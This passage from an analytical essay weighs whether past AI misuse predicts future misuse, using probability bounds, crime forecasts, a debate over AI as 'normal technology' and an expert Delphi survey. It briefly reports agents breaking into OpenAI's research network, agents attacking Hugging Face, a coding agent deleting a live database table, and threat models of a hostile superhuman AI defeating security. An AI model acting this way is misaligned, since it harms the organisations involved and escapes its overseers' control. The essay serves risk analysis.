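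Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts test for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also help against attackers who never use AI. But past software attacks are a less reassuring precedent for biological ones, because engineers could repair most of the damage from the worms they learned from, while deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed. Delaying the release of a model with strong biological skills by a few months could therefore be more useful than delaying a hacking model by the same time, provided that suppliers use the delay to start screening.

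## How far past misuse can predict future misuse

The continuity view relies on many precedents besides the worms and bug-finding tools in the argument for resilience. The inference is that people will misuse AI in much the same ways they have misused existing software. Its strength depends on the number of cases and how they came to light, and it weakens if the conditions that produced them change.

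### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose investigators examine 40 independent cases of AI misuse and find an old crime in every one. If a share p of all cases were of a new kind, the chance of finding none in 40 would be (1 − p)^40. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

The true rate could therefore still be about 7%, or 72 cases in the next thousand, although the 40 cases give no reason to think it is that high. With 400 clean cases, the upper bound would be about 0.7%.

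Real cases are rarely independent. If eight gangs had committed all 40 frauds, each reusing its own methods, the sample would be closer to eight observations than to 40, and the bound for eight is 31%.

Detection also matters, because banks, police and AI companies search for patterns they already know. If they notice 80% of familiar crimes but only 20% of unfamiliar ones, the record will underrepresent unfamiliar crimes, and 40 recorded cases with no unfamiliar crimes among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 24%. Selection can also overrepresent unfamiliar cases, as it may have with the agent incidents of 2026, because companies have more reason to publish a strange case than a dull one.

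The calculation also assumes that the process producing the cases stays the same, and rapid growth in AI capability violates that assumption. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, an agent that manages each step 70% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. Investigators who had watched only this agent would have seen almost nothing but failures. An agent that manages each step 90% of the time would complete the same attack in about 35% of attempts.

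Investigators can also find no new kinds of crime even while such crimes are becoming more common. Suppose new kinds of crime made up 0.5% of cases in the first year and their share doubled every year after that. Investigators who examined ten cases a year would have a 47% chance of finding nothing new in the first four years, even though the share would reach 8% in the fifth. The Cambridge forum data end in December 2025, so they cannot show what criminals did with the models released since.

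Past misuse is still a good guide to future misuse where the amount of crime depends on limits that change more slowly than AI models, such as the difficulty of cashing out and the lack of trust between criminals. It is a poor guide where the main limit was what software could do.

Rare disasters are the hardest to judge from a short record. Chatbots have been public for four years, and no known AI-assisted biological attack has killed thousands of people. If such attacks happened at random at an average of r per year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4r), which is about 5% when r is 0.75. The AI record alone therefore can't rule out an average of three attacks every four years.

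Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, because such attacks were also absent in the decades before chatbots. But that longer record is reassuring only if AI has not made the attacks much easier, and whether it has is the point in dispute.

### Forecasts of new crimes

People who predicted new kinds of crime also have a mixed record. For *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues brought together 31 people from universities, government and industry to rank 20 crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. They considered each crime's harm to victims, how much the criminal would profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop.

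The top group included impersonation by faked audio or video and tailored phishing. Both were good choices, since scammers now clone voices and researchers have shown that AI can personalise phishing emails for a few cents each. The same group included driverless vehicles used as weapons, which have not become a recognisable type of crime, though the 15-year forecast period is not over. The list had no separate entry for sexual images of children or private individuals, an area where AI has since made one of its clearest differences.

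Election deepfakes appeared roughly when people expected them but did less damage than many feared. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Yet Meta later said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone.

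Those figures count items, not votes changed, and Meta had an interest in a reassuring result. They also reflect only the tools of 2024, so treating them as proof that election deepfakes will never matter would repeat the mistake of relying on a short record. Still, the forecasters were mostly right about the technique, but they worried about presidents and missed its main victims, such as teenagers whose classmates made fakes of them.

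Forecasts can also underestimate the pace of change. In 2021, Schneier predicted that AI would find its first serious loopholes in finance, but five years later agents were jumping a gym's waiting list and attacking companies during hacking tests.

These examples suggest that naming a plausible technique is easier than predicting who will use it, against whom, and when. They don't show how often predictions succeed, because people remember the ones that came true or failed spectacularly, and nobody has a complete list of the rest.

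### The charge that AI is abnormal

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues against relying on precedent. Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote it in response to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. Much of the paper's argument depends on that forecast, but its objections to reasoning from past cases can be judged separately.

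One dispute is over risks that Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative, meaning that their true probability might be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing how events will unfold. They count catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals as speculative, and argue that forecasters' probabilities for it have no sound basis because there is no useful set of similar past events and no precise model.

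AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war has no agreed probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 was between 16% and 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. AI Futures Project accepts that probabilities are harder to estimate for AI, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

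AI Futures Project also compares the neglect of speculative risks to early complacency about COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, "growthers" and "base-raters". Growthers extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan. Base-raters doubted the worst scenarios because most of the world changes slowly most of the time, and they turned out to be wrong. AI Futures Project anticipates the objection that this example is cherry-picked, and mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. It answers that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger didn't exist.

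That answer is sound, but the comparison with COVID-19 fits some AI crimes better than others. People who predicted the pandemic's growth were extrapolating the number of infections, which was the harm itself. With AI, the steepest curves usually measure what models can do, and recorded fraud losses have not matched that growth. The comparison fits AI-generated child abuse images better, because the recorded number of these images has risen steeply.

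The critics also think Narayanan and Kapoor drew their precedents from the wrong adopters. The essay's evidence of slow adoption included about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical methods. It also described a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. AI Futures Project points out that doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, and that 76% of those in one survey used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Criminals are even less likely to wait for an institution's approval, so they probably adopt AI more like the doctors than the hospitals.

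A precedent can also fail because it depended on unstated conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to email filters, safer browsers and training as defences against phishing. AI Futures Project argues that such defences work because defenders know which systems are on their side, attackers spend only modest resources on any one victim, and hackers remain subject to the law. None of these conditions would hold for a superhuman AI with hostile aims, and the project compares relying on ordinary security to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service.

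No such AI appeared in the 2026 incidents, but two of the conditions partly failed. OpenAI's test agents broke into the company's research network, and hundreds of agents spent days attacking Hugging Face, which had nothing they needed. The third condition held, since OpenAI is now answering to a court.

Persuasion has been the most direct test of the two positions so far. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their critics see no reason to treat the best human performance so far as the limit, since someone usually surpasses it later. The trials do not settle the question. AI matched human experts in a small phishing trial, did worse than a person in a larger one, and beat briefly trained people in the week-long romance-scam experiment.

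If no past events are similar enough to give the probability of an AI catastrophe, earlier technologies can't show that the probability is low. But Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience partly because it doesn't require knowing the probability. A hospital with good backups is better off whether its attacker is a teenager or an AI agent nobody controls. This argument defends their policy better than it defends the forecast that AI will remain a normal technology.

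### What 272 experts expected

Where there are no precedents, researchers can ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

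The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies would take no additional measures, and again assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

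| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 93 | above 5% | 5–10% |

Fraud was also outside the five risks with the highest average severity, while cyberattacks and weapons were among them. The ranking is hard to interpret because its categories combine different harms, though it seems to place unfamiliar harms above familiar ones. The 21% covers biological weapons and autonomous drones as well as malicious code, so it isn't a forecast for hacking. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research group's own summary, shows that the fraud category includes humiliating and sexual images as well as scams.

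An expert could also give a catastrophic rating without expecting anything new. MIT FutureTech asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years" but didn't specify whether to add up the losses from many small crimes. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by five. Total losses reported to the FBI in 2025 were about $20 billion, so many ordinary frauds could together reach the threshold. But the FBI linked only about 4% of those losses to AI, so the expert's figure would require a much larger AI share or heavy losses elsewhere.

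The experts behind these averages disagreed widely. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% interval around the average runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. That interval measures the precision of the average rather than the spread of the experts' answers, but if all 84 answered, it implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. Some experts must have put the chance of catastrophe above 50%, and many others far below 21%.

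Saeri and colleagues found that experts agreed more about typical harm than about the chance of the worst outcomes. The experts also disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about those with a partial precedent, such as cybercrime. This would be expected if precedents help people predict, but it doesn't show that the experts who relied on them were right.

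The panel may also have been unusually worried. Its members work on AI risk, some volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Sharing answers between rounds can clear up misunderstandings but not remove a bias that most members have. Readers also can't add the percentages to get an overall risk, because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out.

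The experts answered eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, and their comments on AI pursuing its own goals differ as widely as their numbers. One doubted that any AI tool was advanced enough to create its own goals. Another described a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database during a task, and counted that as a goal in conflict with a human one. A third, who came closest of the three to describing the summer of 2026, expected no single superintelligence within five years, but a growing number of narrow agents whose small misalignments would do real economic and social damage.
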